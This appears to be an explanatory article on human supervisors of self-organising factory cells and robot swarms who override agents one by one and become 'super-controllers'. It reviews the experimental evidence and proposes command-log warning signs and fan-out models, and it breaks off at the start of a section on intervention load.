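# How human overseers of self-organising systems become super-controllers, and how to design against it

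## What a super-controller is and how oversight can create one

In a self-organising system, overall order arises from local interactions among the parts, without a central controller. Ant colonies work this way. Engineers have built artificial versions, such as groups of small robots that search an area, factory shuttles that find their own route between machines, and trains whose software settles the running order with nearby trains. A part that makes its own decisions is called an agent. The owners usually still want a person to oversee the system, because agents that respond only to their surroundings can get stuck or work toward the wrong goal. A super-controller is a human overseer whose interventions have grown until he or she makes most of the decisions that the designers had left to the agents.

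The growth can happen one reasonable correction at a time. It could happen in a small factory cell like the one in Valenciennes, France, that Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues used for experiments in *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0* (2021). Seven robots handle the products, and six shuttles carry the products between the robots. Each robot emits a digital signal, called a potential field, that weakens as the robot's queue grows. Shuttles head for strong signals.

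Suppose a supervisor sees a shuttle pass an idle robot and join a queue further on. This looks like a mistake, so the supervisor sends the shuttle back to the idle robot, but a second shuttle was already heading there. The second shuttle now detects a weaker signal, turns towards another robot, and delays a third shuttle whose product needs an operation that only that robot can perform. The supervisor moves the second shuttle out of the way, which creates a queue elsewhere. Ten minutes later, the supervisor is routing all six shuttles by hand and has not looked at the production plan.

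### Self-organisation and emergent behaviour

Definitions of self-organisation differ across biology, physics and engineering. Rigos, Quaglietta and Goverde (2026) reviewed them in *Towards autonomous goal-oriented self-organisation in railways* and distinguished the process from the system that undergoes it. They define self-organisation as the process by which system-wide coordination emerges from local interactions without central control. Each element has its own controller, perceives its immediate environment and follows rules that depend on what it finds there. Sometimes elements can coordinate just by observing one another. For example, at a junction without signals in most countries that drive on the right, drivers give way to the vehicle on their right, so nobody has to direct the traffic.

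Other systems need messages and negotiation. *Self-organizing railway traffic management* (Naldini, Oddi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a process for trains after a disturbance. Each train identifies its neighbours and forms hypotheses about how the traffic should run. The trains check which hypotheses are compatible and select the best ones by consensus. The process then merges the selected hypotheses into a traffic plan that the railway can apply directly. In most research on this problem, a central program decides.

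Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the whole that nobody programmed into the parts. Lee (2001), in *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics*, gives the example of ants looking for food. Positive feedback strengthens trails that other ants have used, while random variation sends some ants elsewhere. The faster a colony establishes its trails, the less thoroughly it searches, and the balance depends on the strength of the feedback and the amount of randomness. No single ant manages this balance. An observer following one straying ant might well think it was lost, but the colony finds new food because some ants stray. Anyone who oversees a robot swarm by watching individual robots faces the same difficulty, because some of what looks like error is part of how the swarm adapts.

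Agents do not always make the best decisions for the system. Rigos and colleagues note that emergent behaviour can be beneficial, neutral or harmful, and that in an engineered system only patterns that serve its goals are acceptable. *The control of myopic behavior in semi-heterarchical production systems*, by Zambrano Rey, Pach and colleagues, describes a characteristic weakness of factories in which every unit has full local autonomy. They react quickly, but their units drift towards what is best locally at the expense of overall performance. Engineers call this myopia, and it is a real problem for a human overseer to correct.

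### Two roles for the human

A human supervisor watches the system and corrects or overrides it. An override replaces an agent's decision with the human's. A human collaborator contributes goals, knowledge and limits, while the agents keep making their own decisions. Suppose the factory has to cut its power consumption. A supervisor might pull shuttles away from the most power-hungry robot one after another. A collaborator would make that robot less attractive to all the shuttles and let them choose their own routes. Designers call this method indirect influence, and it covers changes to goals, parameters, incentives or the environment.

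A human can supervise a system without becoming a super-controller. The abstract of *Natural human role in supervising complex control systems* proposes a "Man On The Loop", a supervisor who guides a large system at the level of its overall behaviour, and contrasts this with "typical micromanagement". *OrchVis* (2025), a design for overseeing teams of AI agents, puts the human firmly in charge rather than treating them as just one more agent, but keeps their role strategic and away from procedural detail. Both proposals keep human authority but try to avoid having the human exercise it agent by agent.

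It is unclear who first used "super-controller" in this sense, but the term may have come from research on self-organising factories, where the problem recurs. *Cooperation models between humans and artificial self-organizing systems* (Zambrano Rey, Carvalho and Trentesaux, 2013) proposed that people and agents should cooperate implicitly, through parameters and incentives. *Designing intelligent manufacturing systems through Human-Machine Cooperation principles* (Pacaux-Lemoine, Trentesaux and colleagues, 2017) later presented an assistance system to support cooperation between operators and a self-organising factory.

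### How one override becomes many

The argument that ordinary oversight can produce a super-controller runs as follows.

1. Nobody can reliably predict the behaviour of the whole system from the local rules of its agents.
2. Designers concentrate on the case in which the agents cope, and leave the human out until something fails.
3. The human then sees a local fault and overrides one agent.
4. The override changes the conditions under which neighbouring agents decide.
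5. Some of those neighbours now produce new faults, or what look like faults, and the human corrects these as well.
6. The human's attention stays on single agents, and planning for the whole lapses.
7. The human ends up deciding for every agent, with less local information than the agents have.

The claim about prediction is the least controversial. Rigos and colleagues write that in the more complex systems one cannot deterministically infer behaviour from interactions, and Lee makes the same point about swarms. An overseer who cannot tell from one agent's action whether the whole system is in trouble also cannot tell how overriding that agent will affect the system.

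Trentesaux and Millot (2016), in *A Human-Centred Design to Break the Myth of the "Magic Human"*, argue that designers who take a technology-centred approach to intelligent factories deliberately ignore the operator as long as the system works correctly, then assume the operator has "magic capabilities" to fix any difficult situation that arises. The operator has no such powers and lacks the information needed for a sound decision, because nobody designed the system to supply it. Trentesaux and Millot want designers to define the human's role early and to divide the work according to what people can and cannot do. They give examples from manufacturing, energy and transport of design approaches that explicitly place a human in the loop. UPHF, the university in Valenciennes where the factory cell stands, lists treating the operator as a "Magic Human" among the shortcomings its own project set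 out to limit.

The complaint is older than self-organising factories. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mostly about chemical and other process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support for any of them. These tasks typically include deciding when to override the automation.

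The evidence is mixed on whether people in this position start overriding single agents. Lee expected that people might watch individual agents and give too little attention to the swarm, but this was a forecast. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge connects this anecdote with the importance of skill to workers, which suggests that operators may take control for reasons other than a fault. Supervisors in some steel plants, by contrast, held back when they should have acted.

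In their work on air traffic control, *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) distinguish anomalies from exceptions. An anomaly is any departure of the process from what people expect, while an exception is a judgement that the other agents are handling the situation badly or are likely to. A queue of shuttles is an anomaly, and it becomes an exception only if the shuttles are not going to clear it themselves. The supervisor in the factory scene made a bad override because he saw a shuttle pass an idle robot and never asked whether another shuttle was about to use it. An interface that shows positions and queues, but not what each shuttle will do next, makes this mistake easy to make.

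An override affects the neighbours almost by definition, since the agents in the system decide by responding to one another. If a dispatcher fixed the route of one train in the scheme of Naldini and colleagues, the nearby trains would have to discard every hypothesis incompatible with that route. Such a change need not be a fault. The whole argument depends on how many new faults an override causes, and that number depends on the system's design.

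Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each override leads on average to *r* further overrides. Counting the first override, the total is then 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *r*) if *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.2 the total is 1.25, and the supervisor would hardly notice the extra work. At 0.5 the total is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. Once *r* reaches 1 the sum has no limit, and the overrides continue until the supervisor gives up or is already directing every agent. The model is crude because it treats *r* as constant, whereas a tired supervisor who has lost track of the system probably has a higher *r* than a fresh one. An experimenter could estimate *r* from a log of commands, although deciding which override led to which would take some judgement.

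The chain breaks when something keeps *r* low. Agents can absorb an override. In the factory cell, if the supervisor sends a shuttle to the wrong robot, the queue there lengthens, the robot's signal weakens, and later shuttles go elsewhere. If there is spare capacity, the disturbance dies out within a few moves and nobody needs to intervene again. A system running close to its limits has less room to absorb overrides, and that is when people are most likely to step in. Rare interventions also break the chain, because the agents have time to settle before the next one. So does an override based on something the agents could not have known, such as a rush order or a machine due for repair. This correction removes a cause of trouble, and there is no reason to expect it to lead to more overrides.

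Most of the evidence that attention stays fixed on single agents comes from experiments with the factory cell. Habib and colleagues report that people who controlled the cell alone had to split their attention constantly between several screens.

The last claim in the argument, that the human decides with less local information, needs a qualification, because agents have partial information too. Rigos and colleagues point out that railway dispatchers have only partial information about passenger loads, the cost of delays and the exact position of trains, and little time to react. The human often knows more about the purpose of the whole operation but less about what is happening at any one point. A super-controller therefore spends the day on local decisions, which a human is worst placed to make, and neglects decisions about the operation as a whole, which the human is there to make.

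### What super-control costs

The first problem the supervisor notices is a heavier workload. According to *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), a review of research on people and robot swarms, working with low-autonomy robots brings considerable workload because the human has to plan and execute low-level actions. Super-control puts the supervisor in the same position even though the robots are capable of more autonomy. The supervisor must also still monitor the whole mission and make decisions about it.

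Bainbridge explains why taking over can add to the work. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again. On taking over, this person may set the process swinging and then have to counteract their own earlier actions. It is also hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a misjudged command. Bainbridge had conventional plants in mind, where the process does not make decisions. In a self-organising system, the agents also respond to each command, so their responses are another possible cause of an odd reading.

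Partial control can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance than without it, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. A supervisor who lets the agents propose actions and then second-guesses each one is in much the same position.

A super-controller is also a single point of failure. Lee describes how a bee colony adjusts its foraging without depending on any individual bee, and engineers hope to get the same robustness from swarms of cheap robots. Once all decisions pass through one person, the system depends on that person's attention, health and communication link. If the supervisor misreads a display, the mistake can spread to every agent, whereas a single agent's mistake would have stayed mostly local.

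Super-control also removes the ability to grow and to adapt quickly on the spot, which is often the reason for choosing self-organisation. *OrchVis* cites work by Kolling and colleagues showing that the effort of directly coordinating *k* agents or subgroups grows at least in proportion to *k*. Doubling the number of robots therefore at least doubles the work, while the supervisor has no more attention to give. Interaction between the agents probably adds to the work, because any pair might get in each other's way, and there are 15 pairs among six agents but 190 among twenty. Adaptation also slows down. A shuttle can react to a broken robot as soon as the robot's signal changes, but under a super-controller it has to wait until a person has noticed the breakdown, worked out what to do and dealt with whatever else was in the queue.

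A small system may still run better under central control, with one competent person in charge, if its agents perform badly and mistakes have serious consequences. The designer should then plan for that person by providing suitable displays, staffing and backup. A super-controller has taken on the job of a central controller without this support.

### The opposite failure

An overseer can also do too little. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of skill and awareness in a person who only monitors automation and must then take over. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues describe factories where processes have become so autonomous that people are unaware of what is running. Those people may still have to change the production plan, reconfigure the system after a breakdown, or free agents from a deadlock.

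Telling the operator to pay closer attention will not solve this. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators also need time to learn what the process is doing, and some manual operators came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who must respond to a sudden alarm does not have that time and acts on minimal information. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control.

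Dekker and Woods describe a 1976 report on supervisors of newly automated steelmaking, who could see little of the automatic process and were often unsure whether, when or how to intervene. They did not know how a manual action would interfere with the automation's attempts to compensate. That worry was sensible, but it frequently led them to let anomalies escalate.

An out-of-the-loop human can become a super-controller within minutes, even though the two look like opposites. A supervisor who watches a well-behaved system for weeks gradually gets out of practice and loses their feel for its normal behaviour. When a machine then breaks down, the supervisor does not know which of the agents' reactions are normal, sees faults everywhere, and starts overriding the agents. The commands are clumsy for the reasons Bainbridge gives, and each one creates more to correct. In the arithmetic above,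 time spent out of the loop raises *r*. This sequence is an inference from separate findings, and confirming it would require an experiment that follows supervisors of self-organising systems for a long time.

A super-controller can also end up out of the loop. A supervisor who is busy with individual shuttles stops following the production plan, and so is out of the loop at the tactical level, where people plan and allocate work, while deeply involved at the operational level of moment-to-moment actions. The supervisor also doesn't see how the agents would have handled the situation, because they no longer get the chance. When exhaustion finally forces the supervisor to let go, the agents take back a system whose state they did not produce, and the supervisor has little idea what they will do with it.

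Designers therefore face a trade-off, because intervening rarely keeps the cascade from starting but also deprives the supervisor of the practice needed to intervene competently. Bainbridge saw the same tension in process plants and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

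## How to recognise a supervisor who is taking over: a self-organising factory cell

A good supervisor and a super-controller can both look busy, so a designer has to know what each one does to tell them apart. Researchers in HUMANISM, a project funded by the French national research agency (ANR), put students in charge of the Valenciennes factory cell and recorded their commands. According to ANR's *HUman-MAchines CooperatioN for flexIble production SysteMs*, the project aimed to help people notice risky emergent behaviour and decide what to do about it.

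### The cell and its controls

The students supervised an emulator, a program that behaves like the cell, rather than the physical cell itself. A projector displayed the emulator's shuttles and production robots on a wooden surface. Two real mobile robots drove around this display and acted out the delivery of raw material and the removal of finished products.

One production robot, W1, loads products onto the six shuttles and unloads them at the end. The other six carry out numbered operations. How strongly a robot attracts a shuttle depends on its distance and on whether it can perform the operation that the product needs, as well as on its queue. There are three types of product:

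- L needs operation 1 three times, and operations 4 and 5 twice each.
- I needs operation 1 twice, and operations 4 and 5 once each.
- T needs operation 1 twice, and operations 2 and 3 once each.

Pacaux-Lemoine, Berdal and colleagues ran the first experiment. The table below rearranges the robot data from their 2021 paper, *Designing human–system cooperation in industry 4.0 with cognitive work analysis*.

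| Operation | Robots that can perform it (time, energy per operation) |
|---|---|
| 1 | W2 (20 s, 500), W5 (20 s, 375), W7 (10 s, 500) |
| 2 | W2 (20 s, 250), W3 (20 s, 250) |
| 3 | W4 (20 s, 450) |
| 4 | W2 (20 s, 475), W4 (20 s, 300), W6 (15 s, 450) |
| 5 | W3 (20 s, 100), W4 (20 s, 100) |

Robots that share an operation can differ a lot in speed and energy use. W7 finishes operation 1 in ten seconds but draws 50 units of energy a second, while W5 takes twice as long and draws about 19. The shuttles have no rule about the cell's total energy use, and such a rule would be hard to build into their local decisions. This is one reason for having a supervisor. Another is that potential fields do not guarantee that the cell meets its production targets, even on a normal day.

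The supervisor can influence the shuttles indirectly with a slider for each production robot. The slider sets the maximum strength of that robot's field, which all the shuttles take into account when they choose. The supervisor can also override a single shuttle by selecting it and pressing a button to send it to a particular robot. In addition, the supervisor decides which products to load and in what order, and sends the mobile robots on errands by clicking on a destination or steering with a joystick.

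### Ten minutes in charge

Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues wanted to test an assistance system they had designed with cognitive work analysis, a method that starts from the purposes and constraints of the work. The system included a planning helper, which compared the demand for each operation with the capacity of the robots, and a digital twin, a simulation that starts from the current state of the cell. With the twin, the supervisor could try new slider settings and see the likely energy use before applying them.

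Twenty-three students took part, and the researchers kept the data from 21. About half had the assistance system. Each student went through a half-hour slide presentation and fifteen minutes of guided practice, then supervised the cell alone for ten minutes. The target was fifteen products (five L, four T and six I). The students knew their score would count towards a bonus on one of their grades, but not what would go wrong.

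The energy limit began to fall after three minutes, and within 45 seconds it was at 65% of its original level. W3 broke down after five minutes. It came back two minutes later according to the paper's timeline, or three according to the text. The energy limit rose to 80% at eight minutes. The cell kept running for three minutes after the deadline so that late products could still count, with a penalty.

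The breakdown of W3 is a good test of a supervisor because it forces every product of every type through W4. W4 was already the only robot that could perform operation 3, and with W3 out it is also the only one that can perform operation 5. A healthy cell would therefore have a queue at W4, and moving shuttles around cannot remove its cause. The supervisor can do more by changing which products enter the cell, since an L needs W4 at least twice during the breakdown and a T needs it only once.

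The assistance system made no significant difference to output or energy use. With about eleven people in each group, though, only a very large effect would have shown up reliably, more than a full standard deviation. There was some sign that the students with assistance planned differently. Of those without it, 55% filled the six shuttles with two products of each type at the start, while the others tried a variety of mixes. In the second batch of six, 27% of the unassisted students chose two of each type, against 8% of the assisted ones. These percentages correspond to three students out of eleven and one out of twelve, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.32 for that difference. (Eleven and twelve also add up to 23, so this analysis seems to include the students whose data the researchers had excluded.)

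Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues write in their abstract that the assistance system gave participants a correct awareness of the situation while keeping their mental workload under control, but their results include no measurement of either. They also present comments that the students wrote after the run, which are more useful for studying super-control.

The students wrote that they had concentrated on tasks at the operational level, which made it hard to benefit from assistance meant for the tactical level. They found the shuttles poor at perceiving which robots could perform the next operation, so they felt they had to direct products by remote control, and this drew them further into detail. Some wished they had spent longer planning before launching production. They asked for shuttles and robots that cooperate more with each other, more autonomy at the operational level, and more advice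 and alerts at the tactical level. They also wanted to see which robot each shuttle was heading for and when it would arrive.

These first-hand comments from the students are the closest thing in the HUMANISM results to a description of people becoming super-controllers. They support the claim that attention sticks to single agents, but are less clear about why. The students blamed the shuttles, and they may have been right, since shuttles that follow potential fields are short-sighted. But a student who has just diverted one shuttle and then sees two others change course could easily get the same impression that the shuttles perceive badly. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to go through the commands one by one.

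Some of the work that occupied the supervisor also involved no override. The production robots had no way to request raw material from the mobile robots, so the supervisor had to notice when stocks ran low and send a mobile robot. The designers had assigned this job to the supervisor. A supervisor who spends half the run on deliveries is overloaded with operational work but has not taken any decision away from an agent.

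### One person or several

Habib and colleagues then asked whether splitting the work would help. In Organisation 1, one participant handled both production and logistics (the mobile robots). In most of the paper, Organisation 2 has two operators who share the work, but the section on the experiment describes three participants per run: one for production, one for logistics, and one who watched the other two and wrote an assessment of them. The counts probably differ because the third participant did not control anything.

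Of the 47 students, 44 provided usable data: 20 in Organisation 1 and 24 in Organisation 2. The 24 would make eight teams of three, but there seem to have been more than eight runs, because Habib and colleagues report an average output of 7.04 products. Eight teams that each finished a whole number of products could average 7.00 or 7.125, but nothing in between. Twenty-four runs with 169 products in total would average 7.04. The students probably took turns at the three tasks. If they did, many of them had the advantage over the solo students of seeing the cell run before their own turn at production.

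The solo group also appears to be the same 23 students who took part in the first experiment. If so, the researchers did not assign people to the two organisations at random, and other differences between the groups could affect the comparison.

To measure workload, the researchers used the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Respondents rate each scale and compare the scales in pairs, choosing which contributed more to their workload. Six scales make fifteen pairs, and a scale's weight is the number of times it is chosen. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by fifteen gives the overall score. For the people who worked alone, the weighted ratings add up to 988.5, so the score is 65.9. On the performance scale, a high rating means the person was dissatisfied with their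 performance.

| Measure (average) | One person | Shared work | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products finished | 6.80 | 7.04 | 0.273 |
| Energy used | 22,000 | 21,300 | 0.259 |
| Energy above the limit | 624 | 418 | 0.106 |
| Overall workload | 65.9 | 64.1 | 0.344 |
| Time pressure, weighted | 246.5 | 190.0 | 0.070 |
| Physical demand, weighted | 8.5 | 43.8 | 0.034 |
| Felt control of the shuttles, 1 to 7 | 4.05 | 4.83 | 0.049 |

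A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if the way of organising the work had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Only two results in this table are significant, and one of them counts against sharing the work, because the people who shared it reported more physical demand.

Habib and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that, contrary to their expectations, teamwork did not significantly affect effectiveness or efficiency. But they also list as a principle, still to be confirmed, that teamwork improves performance by reducing energy consumption and overconsumption, although the p-values for these are 0.259 and 0.106. They write in the abstract that physical demand was lower in teams, but their averages show that it was about five times higher. They give the p-value for this difference as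 0.004 in the text and 0.034 in the table, and the averages and standard deviations give 0.034.

The result on felt control matters most here, since a supervisor who feels in control might have less urge to grab individual shuttles, but it is fragile. Recalculating from the published averages gives the p-value of 0.049 only with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.10. Felt control was also the only one of eleven questions about cooperation with the shuttles to give a statistically significant result. If nothing differed between the groups and the answers were independent, at least one of eleven such tests would still be significant about 43% of the time. Even a real increase would be hard to interpret, because a super-controller who steers every shuttle by hand may feel very much in control.

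The other results don't rule out a benefit from sharing the work either. With groups of this size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about one and a half products, but it could have missed a smaller gain. A factory manager, though, would want quite a large gain before paying for a second operator.

Habib and colleagues also sorted all 44 students into clusters according to their answers and scores. Students who thought more highly of the shuttles' abilities scored better, about 19,600 points against 14,700 (p = 0.026). People who trust the shuttles may leave them alone more and do better as a result. But the students filled in the questionnaire at the end, so those whose run went well for other reasons may have thought better of the shuttles afterwards. This was also one of many comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

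The paper also reports that high scorers felt a heavier workload, 71.3 against 47.9. That would be a reason not to use workload as an alarm, but the figures are inconsistent. With the stated cluster sizes of 20 and 24, the two averages combine to 60.7, while the reported average for all the students was 64.9. The finding needs checking before anyone relies on it. A simpler reason for designers not to rely on workload scores is that a supervisor replanning after a breakdown and one chasing shuttles can both have a heavy workload.

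### The comparisons that are missing

Neither experiment included a run without a human, so the results don't show whether the students did better or worse than the shuttles would have done by themselves. If the second experiment used the same target of fifteen products, its participants finished fewer than half, but the cell might have finished even fewer alone.

A run without a human would have been feasible. Pach, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Reactive control of overall power consumption in flexible manufacturing systems scheduling*, had already used potential fields to control a real manufacturing system under unexpected energy restrictions. For a fair comparison, the HUMANISM researchers would have needed a fixed list of products and a simple rule for the mobile robots, because the supervisor otherwise handles both. They could then have used the same energy limits and breakdown.

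The experiments also did not compare sliders with overrides. All the students could use both, and the researchers varied the assistance or the division of labour. Neither paper reports how often the students used each control. Giving one group only the sliders and another only the shuttle buttons would test the central claim about super-controllers much more directly.

The participants were also students with 45 minutes of preparation rather than experienced operators, and a run lasted only ten minutes. So short a run would miss most of the super-control if it grows with fatigue, while testing novices would exaggerate it if it comes mainly from inexperience.

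### Warning signs in the command log

A command log is available while the supervisor is working, whereas questionnaires come afterwards, and people absorbed in a task are poor judges of how absorbed they are. For each command, the log should record the time, the agent concerned, the old and new settings, and the state of the system. It should also record rush orders, repair notices and anything else the human knew and the agents did not, because overrides based on such information are legitimate. Four signs are worth computing from the log. The students' comments support the first and third, and the second and fourth follow from the argument about how overrides multiply. No study has yet tested any of them as a predictor of super-control.

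The most obvious sign is the share of commands aimed at single agents:

share = overrides of single agents ÷ all commands that affect the agents' decisions

The designer can calculate it over a moving window of about two minutes. The designer should classify commands by whose decision they replace, because a button's position on the screen can mislead. A slider belongs to one robot, but it changes the choices of all the shuttles, so it should not count as an override. In this cell, sending a mobile robot for raw material should stay out of the calculation altogether, because no agent was going to do it. The designer should track that work separately, as a sign that the machines lack a function they need.

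A supervisor who is taking over may also keep overriding the same agent. The designer can measure this as the proportion of overrides that affect an agent the supervisor has already overridden within the last few minutes. If one shuttle needs correcting three times, the first correction did not work, or the supervisor is using the shuttle to solve a problem that lies elsewhere. Repeats are weaker evidence in a small system because they happen more often by chance. If five overrides are spread at random over six shuttles, at least one shuttle will be overridden more than once about 91% of the time, compared with about 19% for fifty shuttles. The designer should therefore compare the number of repeats with what chance would produce.

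The third sign is the time since the last planning action, which in this cell means changing the list or order of products or simulating new settings. A long gap is harmless while nothing changes, so the clock should start at the last event that called for a new plan, such as a breakdown or a lower energy limit. A long gap filled with overrides suggests a super-controller. If the supervisor gives no commands after a breakdown, they may be out of the loop, or they may have seen correctly that the shuttles are adapting without help.

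Commands that undo earlier ones are probably the clearest sign that a supervisor is taking over. For example, the supervisor sends a shuttle to one robot and then back again, or lowers a slider and raises it a minute later. Bainbridge's inexperienced operators, who made the process swing around its target, would leave this kind of trace. A reversal does not count if conditions have changed in the meantime, for instance because a robot is working again, or if the supervisor is handing the choice of robot back to the shuttle, which is a good thing.

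### Reading a log

The following log is invented, but it uses the robots, energy limits and breakdown of the first experiment. The shuttles are labelled A to F, and every shuttle that the supervisor diverts after 5:00 needs operation 4 next. Events are in italics.

| Time | Event or command |
|---|---|
| 2:40 | Adds four L products to the list |
| 3:00 | *Energy limit begins to fall* |
| 3:20 | Lowers the slider of W7 |
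| 4:10 | Sends shuttle B from W7 to W5 |
| 5:00 | *W3 breaks down* |
| 5:10 | Sends shuttle D from W4 to W6 |
| 5:25 | Sends shuttle A from W6 to W2 |
| 5:40 | Sends shuttle D from W6 to W4 |
| 5:55 | Sends shuttle F from W4 to W6 |
| 6:10 | Sends shuttle A from W2 to W6 |
| 6:25 | Sends a mobile robot to restock W4 |
| 6:40 | Sends shuttle D from W4 to W2 |
| 7:00 | *W3 is back in service* |

The supervisor acts reasonably up to the breakdown. By then they have made one planning action, one slider change and one override, so the share is one in three. The slider change is a sensible response to the energy limit, because W7 draws the most power for operation 1.

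During the breakdown the share rises to six out of six, excluding the mobile robot. Three of the six overrides redirect a shuttle the supervisor has already moved since the breakdown. This adds little evidence of a takeover, because six random overrides among six shuttles would produce about two repeats. The two reversals are more serious. Shuttle D goes back to W4 after half a minute, and A goes back to W6 after 45 seconds. By 6:40 the supervisor has sent D to three robots in ninety seconds, and D is still waiting for an operation that takes twenty seconds at most.

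The first override sent a shuttle that needed operation 4 to W6 instead of W4, which made sense because W4 was the only robot available for operations 3 and 5. But W6 uses 450 units of energy for operation 4 where W4 uses 300, and it works faster, so it draws power at twice the rate. The energy limit was at its lowest at the time. This is easy to miss when looking at one shuttle, but someone looking at the whole cell would have to decide whether the shorter queue was worth the energy.

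Meanwhile the four L products from 2:40 are still on the list, and each will need W4 at least twice if it arrives before W3 is back. The supervisor never responds to the breakdown with a new plan. Replacing some of the L products with T products at 5:10 would have reduced the load on W4. Lowering W4's slider would probably also have helped, since shuttles that needed operation 4 would have gone elsewhere while those that needed 3 or 5 would still have come.

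Analysts can also use the log to roughly estimate *r*, the average number of further overrides that each override causes. One analyst might decide that the override at 5:10 was a response to the breakdown, the one at 6:10 was a response to a new queue at W2, and the other four were reactions to earlier overrides. Four of the six are then follow-ups, so *r* is 4/6, or about 0.67. Another analyst might argue that the supervisor created the queue at W2 by sending A there, which makes five of the six follow-ups and raises *r* to about 0.83. Each original override accounts for three overrides, including itself, on the first reading and six on the second. Before comparing supervisors, the analysts would have to agree on what counts as a follow-up.

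Even a high *r* does not prove that the overrides did harm. To check, the designer could restart the digital twin from the cell's state at 5:10 and let the shuttles continue without the six overrides. The HUMANISM twin would suit this well because it uses the same algorithm as the shuttles and runs faster than real time. If the shuttles finish more products alone, or the same number with less energy, the supervisor made things worse. The designer could then repeat the test with logs from many supervisors to see which of the four signs best predicts a bad result. The results could also help the designer set alarm thresholds.

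## Estimating how many interventions one person can handle

Some supervisors take over because they are inexperienced or distrust the agents, while others cannot avoid it because the designers gave them more agents than one person can look after. The usual estimate of that limit is fan-out, the number of agents one person can direct effectively at once.

### Fan-out and neglect time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot before leaving it again.

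fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

If a robot needs 10 seconds of attention and then works well unattended for 50 seconds (its neglect time), one person can look after six robots, because they have time to help five others before the first needs help again. A longer neglect time is not always better. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also takes longer to finish the job.

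Neglect time also depends on the person. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before getting stuck. These times were much longer than those seen in practice. Video recordings showed that people redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots with harder ones. A supervisor who steps in early therefore has a lower fan-out than the robots' abilities would allow.

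Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Dividing activity time by interaction time gives the fan-out. To measure fan-out directly, they gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. Groups of eight people raced to find ten targets in a maze, with prizes for the fastest.

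| What the robot does at an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% of maze blocked | Fan-out, 22% blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off and tries again | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path around what it can sense | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The interface was the same for all three types of robot, so the interaction time should have been the same too. Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time from the other two measurements, because nobody can observe when a person is thinking about a robot. Within each of these two tests, it did not differ significantly between robot types. A smaller screen that forced people to scroll raised interaction time by 25% to 46%.

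*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* (Goodrich, Sujit and colleagues, 2011) describes fan-out as the number of independent, identical robots that one person can manage. It works best for robots that interact little. The shuttles in the Valenciennes factory cell are not independent, because each one changes the queues that the others respond to.

### How the cost of control grows

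In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify commands by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*. They borrow the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms.

- **Constant, O(1).** The operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it up themselves. Drawing the area takes the same effort for five robots as for five hundred.
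- **Proportional to the number of robots, O(*n*).** The operator sets a route for each robot or approves each robot's target. Twice as many robots need twice as much attention, and a second operator can take half of them.
- **Faster than proportional, O(>*n*).** The operator steers two robots that are pushing a box. Correcting one turns the box, so the other needs a correction, and then the first needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis call these "cascading demands".

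The class depends on the command as well as the robots. In the Valenciennes cell, moving one slider influences all six shuttles and would take no more effort with sixty. Sending shuttles to robots one at a time takes effort at least in proportion to the number of shuttles, and more if each diversion disturbs the others. A supervisor who becomes a super-controller moves from the class of command that takes the least effort to the one that takes the most, without any change in the machinery.

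Control that takes the same effort for any number of robots has a drawback. Sycara and Lewis point out that designers largely fix a swarm's goals and behaviour in advance, so an operator may have no command for an unforeseen situation. Researchers are still looking for commands that are expressive but take little effort. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), 17 people in virtual reality steered a swarm by moving a hand through a simulated fluid. They worked faster and reported a lower workload than with the comparison method. Steering should take the same effort however many robots there are, but the study did not show this, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants herded 25 simulated agents into a pen. They penned an average of 20 with a shepherding interface that worked through a helper robot, compared with 10 using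 teleoperation. Every trial started with the same number of agents, so this experiment does not show how effort grows with swarm size either.

### A model of intervention load

Fan-out has no term for the trouble that an intervention causes elsewhere. The following model adds one. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

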